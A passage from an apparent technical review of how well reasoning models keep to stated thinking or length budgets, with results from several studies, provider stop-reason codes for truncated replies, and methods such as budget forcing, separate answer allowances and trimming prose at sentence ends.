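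R1's training had rewarded correct answers in the right format, with nothing for keeping to a length. To see whether a reward for length would help, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on a number game. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 18 from 73, 91 and 36. The prompt stated a thinking budget, and the researchers compared two rewards for keeping to it:

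- One gave a bonus to any response shorter than the budget. The model learned to write very short responses, which met the budget but were not much use.
- The other gave the bonus only to responses close to the budget. "Close" meant within 600 tokens at first and within 100 later, so that the model could learn the game before it had to be precise about length.

Only the second reward made the model follow the budget consistently. Stating the budget during training without rewarding the model for following it was not enough. The model trained with the second reward was more accurate with a larger budget, but still less accurate than a model trained without any length reward. The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of control, but it used a 3-billion-parameter model playing one simple game, so it doesn't show whether the same recipe would work for R1 on AIME.

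### Two Qwen3 models on school mathematics

Verma ran a similar test on the much easier problems of GSM8K. The prompt told two Qwen3 models to keep their thinking under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. The results are averages over five runs:

| Limit | Qwen3-8B used | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B used | Accuracy |
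|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 (+69%) | 92.0% | 397 (+55%) | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 (+30%) | 90.0% | 479 (−6%) | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 (−28%) | 89.3% | 565 (−45%) | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B went over the 256-token limit on 82.5% of problems. It went over the 1,024-token limit on 15.7%, although its average length under that limit was well below 1,024 tokens. Accuracy varied no more between limits than between runs.

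Verma concludes that a larger stated budget didn't raise accuracy and a smaller one didn't reduce cost. The first claim is right, but the second is too strong. Asking for 256 tokens instead of 1,024 cut Qwen3-8B's thinking by 41% and the larger model's by 30%, with no sign of lost accuracy. Asking for fewer tokens can therefore reduce cost, but it can't ensure that every trace stays under 256 tokens.

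The 1,024-token limit also barely constrained Qwen3-8B, whose GSM8K outputs in *The Coupling Tax* averaged almost exactly 1,024 tokens. Most of its traces would have fit under the limit without any instruction.

### A one-sentence budget for Qwen3.5-4B

The third test used a much shorter instruction. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) inserted the sentence "You have a N-token reasoning budget" just after the marker that opens the model's thinking. N was 4,000 or 16,000, while the actual cap stayed at 64,000 tokens. The problems came from AIME 2024 and 2025.

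They tested Qwen3.5-4B as released, and two further versions that they had trained with the sentence in place, one for each budget:

| Version | Stated budget | Average tokens without the sentence | Average tokens with it | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 4,000 | 27,300 | 23,400 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| As released | 16,000 | 27,300 | 23,400 | 76.1% | 77.2% |
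| Trained with the 4,000 budget | 4,000 | 5,600 | 2,500 | 52.2% | 38.3% |
| Trained with the 16,000 budget | 16,000 | 10,600 | 9,300 | 65.0% | 59.4% |

The released model used nearly six times the smaller budget and about one and a half times the larger one. Its output was 14% shorter with either budget in the prompt than with none. Mentioning a budget may have made the model a little briefer, but the size of the budget apparently made no difference.

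Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether the model had overlooked the sentence because it was in such an unusual place. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, they moved the sentence to the user's message and to the system prompt, and neither move changed the length or accuracy much. They also trained separate versions for each position, and these also differed little.

Training under a cap made the models much briefer, even without the sentence. Adding the sentence more than halved the output of the version trained for 4,000 tokens, but that version then used less than two-thirds of its budget on average and lost 14 points of accuracy. It seems to have learned to treat the sentence as a signal to be brief rather than as a budget it could use in full.

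That reading depends on an ambiguous detail in the paper. The test description and the figure caption both give every version a 64,000-token cap, but according to another sentence, the software truncated the trained versions at the stated budget. If that happened during this evaluation as well as in training, truncation could explain part of both the shortening and the lost accuracy.

### One number for comparing the tests

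The three tests used different models, problems and budgets, so their averages are hard to compare directly. A simple measure is how much the thinking grows when the stated budget grows:

tracking = log(tokens used at the larger budget / tokens used at the smaller) ÷ log(larger budget / smaller budget)

Qwen3-8B used 1.70 times as many tokens when its budget was four times as large, which gives a value of log 1.70 / log 4, or 0.38. A value of 1 means that doubling the budget doubles the length of the thinking, and 0 means that changing the budget has no effect.

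| Model and problems | Budgets compared | Tokens used | Tracking | Effect of doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 256 and 1,024 | 433 and 735 | 0.38 | 30% more thinking |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K | 256 and 1,024 | 397 and 565 | 0.25 | 19% more |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 1,000 and 32,000 | About 26% more at 32,000 | 0.07 | 5% more |
| Qwen3.5-4B as released, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4,000 and 16,000 | 23,400 at both | 0.00 | No change |

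For comparison, Kimi K3's visible answers under 50-word and 200-word limits in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's test work out at 0.99.

A model can obey its limits and still have a low tracking value. If the prompt says "at most 1,024 tokens" and the model needs only 700, it should keep using 700 when the limit rises to 2,048. Its tracking would then be zero, even though it obeyed both limits. Verma's figures for 1,024 tokens are mostly of this kind, and calling them an "undershoot" makes them sound worse than they are.

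For Qwen3-8B, tracking was 0.62 between 256 and 512 tokens, where both limits were below the model's usual length, but only 0.14 between 512 and 1,024. The overall value of 0.38 therefore understates how much the model responded to limits that required it to shorten its thinking. The larger Qwen3 model had similar values for both steps, 0.27 and 0.24.

The same explanation does not account for the two lowest values in the table. R1's main prompt specified an approximate length, so R1 should have thought for longer when that length increased. Both of Qwen3.5-4B's budgets were well below the 27,300 tokens it wrote without a budget.

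Tracking helps in deciding whether a smaller budget is likely to save tokens, but the violation rate is still needed to judge whether the model can be trusted to stay within it. A model that always used exactly twice its limit would have a perfect tracking score of 1 while breaking every limit.

### The same limit on thinking and on visible text

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the same rules to thinking and visible answers in the same models, so differences between models could not explain the gap between the two. They gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with one of six rules about how to write the reasoning. One rule was a word limit, such as "When reasoning, respond with less than 80 words." Others required a particular language, capital letters only, or no commas.

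On average, the models followed the rules 15.6% of the time when the rules applied to the hidden trace, and 57.3% of the time when the models had to write their reasoning in the visible response. Qwen3-235B, the best of the six models on visible text, scored 78.7% there and 25.0% on the hidden trace. These averages cover all six rules, not just length, so they show a general difficulty with following instructions about thinking.

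Each word limit in this test was the length that 20% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces would have stayed under with no instruction, according to the appendix, so that model should comply about 20% of the time even if it ignores the limit. GPT-OSS-120B typically wrote the shortest traces, so the other five models would probably have met the limits less often by chance, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

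Kwon and colleagues also told the models when they had broken the rule and let them try again. Compliance with the word limit improved more than compliance with most other rules. They caution that second attempts were often shorter anyway, because the model was now reasoning about the whole exchange and not just the question.

A limit can be so small that a model breaks it just by restating it. When asked to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words, R1 began its trace by restating the limit in a sentence of more than five words.

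### Closed models

Providers of closed models usually hide the reasoning traces, but they report token counts, which are enough to test a token limit. However, most available tests of these models set the budget through the provider's software, and the model may never receive that number as text. These tests are better evidence of how much the models think than of whether they follow a written limit.

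Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested two closed and two open reasoning models on short business decisions designed to reveal biases such as anchoring. A gateway service passed the same thinking limit to all four providers. These are the average tokens used:

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
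| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 thinking model | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude never exceeded a limit and used far fewer tokens than the larger ones allowed. GPT-5.1 used almost the same small number of tokens at all three limits, because the gateway converts a token limit for OpenAI's models into a general effort level, and the three limits evidently had the same effect. Nothing enforced the limit for the two open models, R1 and Qwen3. R1 exceeded 1,024 tokens in 79% of calls, and Qwen3 did so in 52%. Kraishan also set the limit to zero, and both models still used more than 1,000 tokens on average.

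The thinking-limit setting looked identical for all four models but had three different effects. Anyone who sets such a limit through a gateway should therefore check the reported token counts before relying on it.

On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) compared a "low" setting of 1,024 reasoning tokens with a "medium" setting of 8,192 for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The eightfold increase added only 342 to 788 tokens per question, and accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. At the medium setting, the models used 7% to 20% of the tokens allowed.

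GPT-5.4 responded to the setting more than those figures suggest. It averaged 590 tokens at the medium setting, at least 342 more than at the low one, so it used at most 248 at the low setting. That puts its tracking at about 0.42 or higher, above every open model in the earlier table. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 1,611 tokens at the medium setting, and the same calculation puts its tracking at 0.32 or lower. If GPT-5.4 was given an effort level instead of a number, as GPT-5.1 was in Kraishan's test, its higher value is weak evidence of how well it keeps token limits.

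The older Gemini 2.5 Flash varied its thinking length even less. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of search accuracy, it typically used 600 to 850 thinking tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. Even the smallest budget was more than the model normally used, so it never had to shorten its thinking.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports the closest available result to a test of a written limit on a closed frontier model. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1,586 tokens when told to think for at most 2,048, and 2,581 with a budget of about 8,000. This gives a tracking value of roughly 0.35, close to Qwen3-8B's, but Gemini's average stayed within the tight limit. Its accuracy was far lower at that limit, whereas the open models overshot and lost no accuracy. An average doesn't show how many individual traces were too long, but this is the best evidence that not every reasoning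 model ignores a tight limit.

### How far the pattern holds

Across these tests, the length of a trace depends much more on the problem than on the stated budget. R1 used about 1,600 tokens on Kraishan's business decisions and about five times as many, 8,000, on AIME. Multiplying the stated budget by 32 on AIME changed the length by about a quarter. The two tests may have used different releases of R1, but that is unlikely to explain the fivefold gap.

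The natural length also differs between models on the same problems. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-4B's median output on GSM8K was 3,744 tokens, about five times Qwen3-8B's average. A limit of 1,024 tokens on GSM8K is therefore generous for Qwen3-8B and severe for Qwen3.5-4B. On a harder set of mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-4B's median was 19,056 tokens.

The evidence for the pattern is still narrow. The three main tests use only mathematics problems and cover four models, one of them large (R1). The hardest problems also went to different models from the easiest ones, so it isn't clear whether R1 and Qwen3.5-4B tracked their budgets worse because of the models or because AIME problems are hard to solve briefly. Evidence from programming tasks points the same way, with one exception. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) told seven small open models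 to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens, and only OLMo3-7B clearly went over less often, in 22% of cases instead of 36%.

Newer closed models could well do better, since many recent models keep closely to word limits on their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 already have successors, and none of these tests shows how the newest models respond to a written limit on their thinking.

A user can find out with a small test:

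1. Run about 100 typical prompts with no stated limit and a generous cap, and record the median number of thinking tokens from the provider's count.
2. Run the same prompts with a stated limit of half that median, and again with a quarter of it.
3. Compare the average tokens used, the share of traces over each limit, and the accuracy.

Suppose that the median and average are both 2,000 tokens, and that the model averages 1,500 under a limit of 1,000 and 1,200 under a limit of 500. Its tracking is 0.32. The smaller limit saves 40% of the thinking tokens, which is useful if accuracy doesn't drop, but the average trace is more than twice the limit.

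## Cutting the output off and still getting an answer

A cap is the only firm limit on output length, but it often stops a model before it has answered. The software can then discard the output, ask again, or make the model answer from the reasoning it has written so far. Which it does can change a score by tens of points.

### How a reply signals that it reached the cap

When a reply reaches its cap, the service returns the text written so far, along with a code for why generation stopped. The names differ between providers, and OpenAI has two sets of them because it runs two interfaces:

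| Service | Setting for the cap | Signal that the cap ended the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `max_tokens` | stop reason `max_tokens` |
| OpenAI, Responses | `max_output_tokens` | status `incomplete`, with the reason `max_output_tokens` |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions (reasoning models) | `max_completion_tokens` | finish reason `length` |
| Google | maximum output tokens | finish reason `MAX_TOKENS` |

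A truncated reply doesn't count as an error. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the stop reason arrives inside a successful response, whereas an error has its own status code. A program that checks only for errors will therefore treat a truncated reply as complete.

Some related codes are easy to misread. Anthropic has a separate stop reason for replies that fill the model's context window (the total space for prompt and output), and recommends treating those as truncated too. According to Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*, Google's `STOP` covers both a natural ending and a stop sequence (text the user has told the software to stop at), so you can't tell from the code alone which one occurred.

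People who run their own models should record whether each output ended with an end-of-sequence token, because guessing from the length is less reliable. *The Coupling Tax* counts an output as finished if it used less than 95% of the cap. By that rule, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's outputs on GSM8K finished under a 512-token cap. Counting every output shorter than the cap as finished gives 41.3%.

A reply that hits the cap may also contain no visible text. In a bug report on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a user describes asking GPT-5.4 to explain relativity with reasoning switched off and a cap of 100 tokens. The model used all 100 on reasoning anyway, and the reply was an empty string with the finish reason `length`. This is one user's report, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since. OpenAI's sample code checks for this outcome, printing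 the partial text if there is any and otherwise reporting that the tokens ran out during reasoning.

Each of these caps applies to a single request, so an agent that makes forty requests gets forty separate caps. Anthropic's advisory task budgets instead cover the whole job.

### Discard, retry, continue or keep

In a test, the simplest policy is to keep truncated outputs and score them by a rule fixed in advance, since discarding them leaves mostly the easy problems. In a service, the software can show the partial text with a warning, as Anthropic's sample code does by adding a note that the response is incomplete.

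Some partial outputs are useless, such as a tool call (a structured request to run a program) that breaks off halfway. Anthropic says the user then has to retry with a higher cap. Retrying with the same cap makes sense only if the software picks tokens with some randomness, because always picking the most probable token will normally produce the same text with the same cutoff.

Continuing the reply avoids paying to generate the first part twice. Anthropic's example sends back the original question and the partial reply, followed by "Please continue from where you left off." It makes up to three requests, each capped at 4,096 output tokens, and joins the pieces. If all three reach the cap, the 12,288 output tokens cost about 25 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's prices. The second and third requests also include the earlier pieces as input, which adds about 5 cents.

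Continuing a truncated reply gives up the original limit, since the joined reply can be three times as long as the cap. This suits a cap meant only to catch accidents. Anthropic's example also carries over only the visible text, so if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, there is nothing to continue from.

Another option is to retry with thinking switched off. Xu and Chen studied one case in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which involved an automated search for better prompts and retry rules for a small Qwen model tuned on the biology of ageing. The search found that retrying without thinking whenever the first call had used nearly all its tokens raised scores, including on new questions. A later audit reran the original setup on 556 questions and got no readable answers. Switching thinking off from the start did about as well as the retry rule and used less than half the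 tokens.

Xu and Chen then ran four studies with rules fixed in advance. In the first two, switching thinking off beat capped thinking in 7 of 12 comparisons, mainly because it produced readable answers in cases where capped thinking had produced none. If a large share of first attempts reach the cap, it's worth testing the model without thinking before building anything more complex.

### Forcing an ending

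A forced ending stops the thinking at a set count but lets the model go on to write its answer. The method comes from Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, who call it "budget forcing". They trained an existing model on only 1,000 worked problems, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and then controlled the length of its thinking with software:

1. The model starts its reasoning trace, and the software counts the tokens.
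2. If the model writes its end-of-thinking marker before the limit, the software does nothing.
3. If the count reaches the limit first, the software adds the end-of-thinking marker itself. It can also add a cue such as "Final Answer:".
4. The model continues from there and writes an answer. Its unfinished reasoning is still part of the text it reads.

This works because the model predicts each token from the text before it. A marker that the software inserted is identical to one the model wrote, and in training an answer always followed the marker.

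Software can also make a model think for longer by removing the end-of-thinking marker and adding the word "Wait". This raised the s1 model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, but it doesn't help every model. Zavidnyi and colleagues did it up to four times per trace with the version of Qwen3.5-4B they had trained under a 4,000-token cap. With 64,000 tokens available, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens but gained nothing on AIME and at most five points on two other tests.

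Muennighoff and colleagues compared forced endings with budgets stated in the prompt. They measured what they call control, the share of test runs in which the amount of thinking stayed within the limit. Forced endings scored 100% by design. Prompted budgets scored 40%, even though the researchers had trained the model on such prompts. The 40% is two runs out of five, so it's a rough figure, but in later tests reasoning models also mostly didn't keep to a stated budget.

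Muennighoff and colleagues also tried sampling repeatedly until a trace fit the limit. This always meets the limit too, but a tight limit can take many attempts, and the user pays for all of them. Accuracy fell as the limit became looser. They suggest that short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

The main practical restriction is that the software must be able to edit the text while the model is writing it. People who run open models can do this, but users of closed models with hidden reasoning generally can't.

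### Separate allowances for thinking and the answer

Forcing a model to stop thinking only helps if there are tokens left for the answer. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the thinking and the answer separate limits and set the overall cap to their sum. With 2,048 tokens for thinking and 256 for the answer, a model that uses all 2,048 can still reply.

*The Coupling Tax* measures what happens without this separation. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, sharing one cap left Qwen3-8B 36 points worse off with thinking than without it. The researchers then tried separate allowances on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-level problems. Their method has three stages:

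1. The model tries each problem without thinking, in at most 512 tokens. If it finishes, the software keeps the answer. This settled 216 of the 500 problems.
2. On the other 284, the model thinks for up to 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. If it finishes, the software keeps that answer.
3. If the thinking is cut off, the same model reads the unfinished trace with thinking switched off, and has 256 tokens to write an answer.

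The table compares this with three alternatives. In the "two-stage" row, the model starts with the same short attempt, but the thinking and the answer share one cap. Average output tokens are in brackets.

| Method | Limit of 2,048 | Limit of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 68.4% (585) | 68.6% (684) |
| Thinking, shared cap | 54.8% (1,706) | 71.0% (2,567) |
| Two-stage, shared cap | 55.0% (1,590) | 71.8% (2,565) |
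| Three-stage, separate allowances | 67.2% (1,573) | 74.0% (2,401) |

The last two rows differ mainly in what happens to the unfinished traces. With the smaller limit, 259 traces were unfinished, and giving them a separate answer allowance produced a net gain of 61 correct answers. With the larger limit, 157 were unfinished, and the net gain was 11. A more generous answer stage, with 512 tokens and a second try if the software couldn't find an answer, raised accuracy at the larger limit from 74.0% to 78.8%.

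Giving thinking and the answer separate allowances recovers the accuracy lost when they share a cap, but it doesn't make thinking worthwhile. At 2,048 tokens, the model still scored slightly higher without thinking, using little more than a third of the tokens. On GSM8K, a version of the method with smaller allowances scored 91.4% with 204 tokens per problem, while the model without thinking scored 93.1% with 152.

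Asking for five answers without thinking and taking the most common one scored 76.6%, close to the 78.8% result, with almost the same number of output tokens. Those token counts leave out the unfinished traces that the answer stage takes as input. Including them raises the total for the 78.8% result from 2,645 tokens to 3,931.

Qwen3.5-27B lost 77 points when sharing a 512-token cap, and the long traces of the newer Qwen3.5 generation are a more likely explanation than the model's size. *The Coupling Tax* cites this loss as evidence that the penalty for sharing a cap grows with model size, but the larger Qwen3-32B lost only 38 points in a smaller test of 120 problems, about the same as Qwen3-8B.

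### When thinking uses up 32,000 tokens

A cap of 512 or 2,048 tokens is tight for a reasoning model. Twist and colleagues tested a much larger cap on programming tasks, where the answer itself can be long. They gave seven open models 32,000 tokens for thinking and code together and counted how often the thinking used all of them, which they call overflow. A model that overflows produces no code to test, so it fails the task however good its reasoning was.

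The models were Qwen3 in three sizes (8B, 14B and 32B), OLMo3-7B, NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B and CodeReason-7B, and Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They did six kinds of task:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model has to do | How often thinking overflowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 542 | Write a short function | Rarely, but 27.7% for OpenReason-7B |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | Write practical code using software libraries | Less often than on contest problems |
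| LiveCodeBench | 342 | Solve recent programming-contest problems | Often for several models |
| CodeContests | 165 | Solve other programming-contest problems | Often for several models |
| CRUX-Input | 800 | Work out which input gives a certain output | Often for three models |
| CRUX-Output | 800 | Work out what a short function returns | Rarely for most models |

For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the outputs overflowed. Many outputs overflowed even on CRUX-Input, which needs only a short answer, so long code was not the main cause. Within the Qwen family, larger models overflowed much less often, and Qwen3-32B almost never did on the easier benchmarks.

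Most of the overflows were loops. In 94% of the overflowing outputs, a passage repeated at least three times and covered at least 2,000 characters, though the figure for OLMo3-7B was only 62%. A larger cap would therefore mostly have produced more repetition. By contrast, 99% of the traces that passed 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer contained no loop. A long trace may therefore be worth waiting for if it isn't repeating, but almost never once it has started to repeat.

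The loop rate may be lower in ordinary use. The software always took the most probable token, and Twist and colleagues note that choosing tokens differently could change how often models loop.

Switching thinking off would prevent overflow altogether, but models that use their thinking well would score much lower on some benchmarks. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests. It brought no consistent benefit on EvalPlus and BigCodeBench.

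#### Asking the models to think less

Twist and colleagues first tried to prevent overflow through the prompt. They compared the plain task with four added instructions:

- keep the reasoning brief and make sure to answer
- use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens
- skip the step-by-step reasoning and briefly consider aspects such as inputs, outputs and edge cases
- make a plan, then carry it out

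The third instruction had the best single result, cutting Qwen3-8B's average overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6% with similar accuracy. But the first and third instructions lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points on Qwen3-32B, which had hardly any overflow to begin with.

The 8,000-token instruction was safer for Qwen3-32B, whose accuracy barely changed, but it clearly reduced long reasoning only in OLMo3-7B. With it, OpenReason-7B went over 8,000 tokens more often. The models that overflowed most were also the hardest to control by prompting. Even with the best prompt for each, Llama-R1-8B overflowed on more than 34% of tasks and CodeReason-7B on more than 45%. Every added instruction made OpenReason-7B overflow more.

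#### Forcing the models to stop

The researchers then used forced endings, with limits on thinking from zero to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. The overall cap stayed at 32,000 tokens, which always left at least 4,000 for the answer.

For most models, accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens of thinking and then levelled off. CodeReason-7B gained the most, scoring almost 20 points higher with a moderate limit than with no forced ending. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also improved at suitable limits, and the two larger Qwen models matched or slightly exceeded their usual scores. OpenReason-7B did best with no thinking.

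The best limit also depended on the task. The stronger models often kept improving on contest problems as the limit rose, while the Qwen models got most of the benefit on the CRUX tasks from the first few thousand tokens.

Token use fell sharply for models that overflowed often. Llama-R1-8B's average output fell from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900 with its best limit. It used about 61,000 tokens per correct answer instead of 300,000, counting the tokens in its wrong answers.

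These figures somewhat overstate the gain, because Twist and colleagues chose each model's best limit using the same tasks used to report the results. A user who has to choose a limit in advance should expect a smaller gain. Still, the pattern across the seven models is fairly clear. An instruction in the prompt is easy to add and sometimes works very well, but it can also backfire, so it needs testing on each model. A forced ending at least guarantees that the model has a chance to answer.

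### Forced answers when nearly every output is truncated

How much a forced ending helps depends on what the model could have scored without it. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested an extreme case by giving Qwen3.5-4B only 4,000 tokens on problems where it usually writes far more. If an output reached the limit with no readable answer, the software inserted the end-of-thinking marker and a cue, then allowed a short answer.

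| Benchmark | Outputs truncated at 4,000 tokens | Gain from forced answers | Outputs truncated at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 100% | +8.9 points | 6.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.8% | +56.2 points | 0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 97.1% | +14.5 points | 45.1% |

Almost every ordinary output was truncated, so the model's scores could hardly have fallen. The size of each gain largely reflects the kind of answer the test requires. GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing on the truncated questions would have gained about 24 points, less than half the measured gain. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless, and a model that hasn't finished the calculation usually has no answer to give. LiveCodeBench requires a working program.

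The comparison also doesn't show how much the 4,000 tokens of thinking contributed. The model might have answered many of the GPQA questions directly, and testing that would require a run with thinking switched off. For a user who has already paid for the thinking, though, a forced answer is clearly better than an empty reply.

The last column shows that 45% of the outputs on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, hit the cap even at 64,000 tokens. Many of these were probably loops, judging by what Twist and colleagues found in other small models.

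### Handing the unfinished reasoning to another model

A different model can answer from a trace than the one that wrote it. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave unfinished traces to Jev, a decision model. A decision model scores a fixed list of options in a single step and writes no text, which makes it much cheaper to run than a reasoning model.

The researchers recorded full traces from seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, on five multiple-choice benchmarks in science, medicine and general knowledge. They then cut the traces at various lengths and compared two ways of getting an answer. In one, the reasoning model had to answer from its own unfinished trace. In the other, Jev answered from the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the trace. If a model had finished within the limit, both methods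 kept its answer.

| Limit on thinking | Jev answers | Reasoning model answers | Cost with Jev, as a share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.0% | 53.4% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 73.9% | 65.5% | 19.1% |
| 1,500 | 75.8% | 71.7% | 34.5% |
| 4,000 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| 16,000 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 84.1% |
| 64,000 | 77.2% | 77.1% | 99.8% |

With no limit, the models averaged 76.9%. Cutting them off at 1,500 tokens and letting Jev answer reduced the cost by about two thirds and the average by 1.1 points. Forcing the reasoning models to answer for themselves cost slightly more than using Jev and lowered the average by 5.2 points. On the questions where the models were cut off, Jev scored 8.6 points higher than they did.

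In the first row, with no reasoning to read, Jev already led by 14.6 points, so much of its advantage may come from knowing the answers rather than from making better use of unfinished reasoning. Another comparison in the study supports this. GPT-6 Luna, used in the same role, scored 54.2% from the questions alone, close to the reasoning models' 53.4%. At 1,500 tokens, it scored 72.9%, only 1.2 points above them. Switching to a different reader apparently helps much less when it is no better at the questions to begin with.

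The reasoning still matters on hard questions. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the five benchmarks, Jev scored 32.2% from the questions alone and 49.9% with up to 1,500 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning models read the whole trace, whereas Jev read only the end, so Wang and colleagues checked whether this put the forced answers at a disadvantage. Giving both the same 1,000 tokens hardly changed the gap. The method of forcing made some difference. With the five reasoning models whose provider supported a stricter method, Jev's overall lead was 2.9 points instead of 4.1.

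Stopping at the same count for every question wastes tokens on the easy ones. Wang and colleagues also tried asking Jev for an answer every 500 tokens and stopping once the answer seemed settled. Their software chose between such rules and fixed limits using some of the questions, and they tested its choice on the rest. This saved 71.3% of the cost and lost 0.6 points. All the savings are estimates from recorded traces, and a live system might not stop a model as promptly.

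The method can only choose from a list of options. It would suit sorting, grading or selecting an agent's next action, but it can't write the program or essay that a truncated output was leading up to.

### Stopping prose at the end of a sentence

With prose, the usual problem is that the cap cuts off useful text mid-sentence. If a sentence ends within the limit, the software can end the text at the last complete one instead.

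Nishida and Ishiguro (2026), in *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, found that an overlong description can usually be cut at an earlier sentence end and still meet its limits. They asked Qwen models to describe photographs in either 15 to 20 or 30 to 40 words, and also limited the number of sentences. A 32-billion-parameter model that they had trained for a similar task wrote too much in 253 of 400 longer descriptions. In 232 of the 253, or 92%, the text up to an earlier sentence end met both the word range and the sentence count.

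They therefore had the software stop at the first sentence end where the text had enough words and sentences. If the request is for 30 to 40 words and the sentences have 14, 12, 11 and 9 words, the software stops after the third sentence, at 37 words. The rule can't keep the text within the range if one sentence takes the total from below it to above it. If the third sentence had 17 words, the total would go from 26 to 43, and the software would stop three words over the limit.

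With the rule, the share of the 32-billion-parameter model's descriptions that met all the length, vocabulary and grammar requirements rose from 11.5% to 34.6%. For the same model without special training, the share rose from 4.8% to 35.0%. Smaller models, which overshot less, gained between 0.3 and 6.3 percentage points.

In an automated check of one version of the large model, the share of a picture's important facts included in the description fell by 4.8 percentage points when the descriptions were shortened. The share of statements that were correct rose slightly, perhaps because fewer sentences meant fewer chances to make a mistake. The rule also shortened the wait for a typical description a little, from 2.60 to 2.29 seconds, because the model stopped writing sooner.

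This rule needs a minimum length, or the output would end after the first sentence. With only a maximum, the software can let the model finish and then trim the text back to the last sentence end within the limit. That also works with closed models, although the user still pays for the trimmed words.

Both versions suit text whose later sentences add detail, such as a description or a news summary. They work poorly for an argument that ends with its conclusion, because they remove the conclusion first.

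## Why models miss the limit, and what training changes

A model can miss a length limit because it has no reliable count of what it has written, because training got it used to writing at other lengths, or because it can't take back text it has already written. There is evidence for each cause, and all three can affect the same reply. Training can make a model follow limits much more closely, but it can also accidentally build a limit into the model, so that allowing longer replies no longer helps.

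### Counting, habit and revision

If models miss limits for lack of a count, giving them one should help. *Length Value Model* compares several ways of doing this with Qwen2.5-7B, on a version of LIFEBENCH that states its limits in tokens instead of words. These are the results for exact targets from 32 to 1,024 tokens, where a call is one run of the model to write or revise text:

| Method | Calls | Mean absolute deviation | Length Score |
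|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| Countdown markers that the model writes itself | 1 | 141% | 28.8 |
| Eight separate replies, keeping the closest | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
| Software inserts the true count at pauses | 8 | 16% | 66.6 |
| Software reports the error and the model revises | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |

Inserting the true count during the reply cut the average miss from 71% to 16%. The countdown, which made GPT-4.1 far more exact, did not help this smaller model, probably because the model still has to do the counting itself. The inserted count does not explain all of the improvement, since writing eight replies and keeping the closest was enough to reduce the miss to 29%.

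In the last two rows, it made little difference with eight calls whether the model received a count while writing or revised a complete draft. With two calls, revising missed by 20% and the inserted count by 43%. The chance to rewrite therefore seems to help, although two calls allow only one inserted count, which puts that method at a disadvantage.

Reasoning models can draft and revise before they answer. In the same benchmark, thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on exact targets from 35.5 to 53.2 and GPT-5.4's from 37.4 to 47.8. But Opus's mean absolute deviation rose from 66% to 87%, so more of its replies must have come close to the target while others missed by a wider margin.

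Training examples can change how much a model writes on the same problems. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on two sets of worked solutions, one averaging 837 tokens and the other 7,677. On GSM8K, the copy trained on the short solutions wrote 1,004 tokens on average, and the other wrote 1,983. On a harder set of problems, the averages were 3,043 and 4,001. The solutions differed in more than length, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long ones and the small model wrote the short ones itself.

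### What the hidden states contain

*Length Representations in Large Language Models* tests whether models internally track how many tokens they have written. For every token, each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to later layers. The researchers had Llama, Phi and Qwen models shorten single sentences, and saved each output token's hidden states and its position in the output. They then trained a small neural network to predict the position from the hidden states alone.

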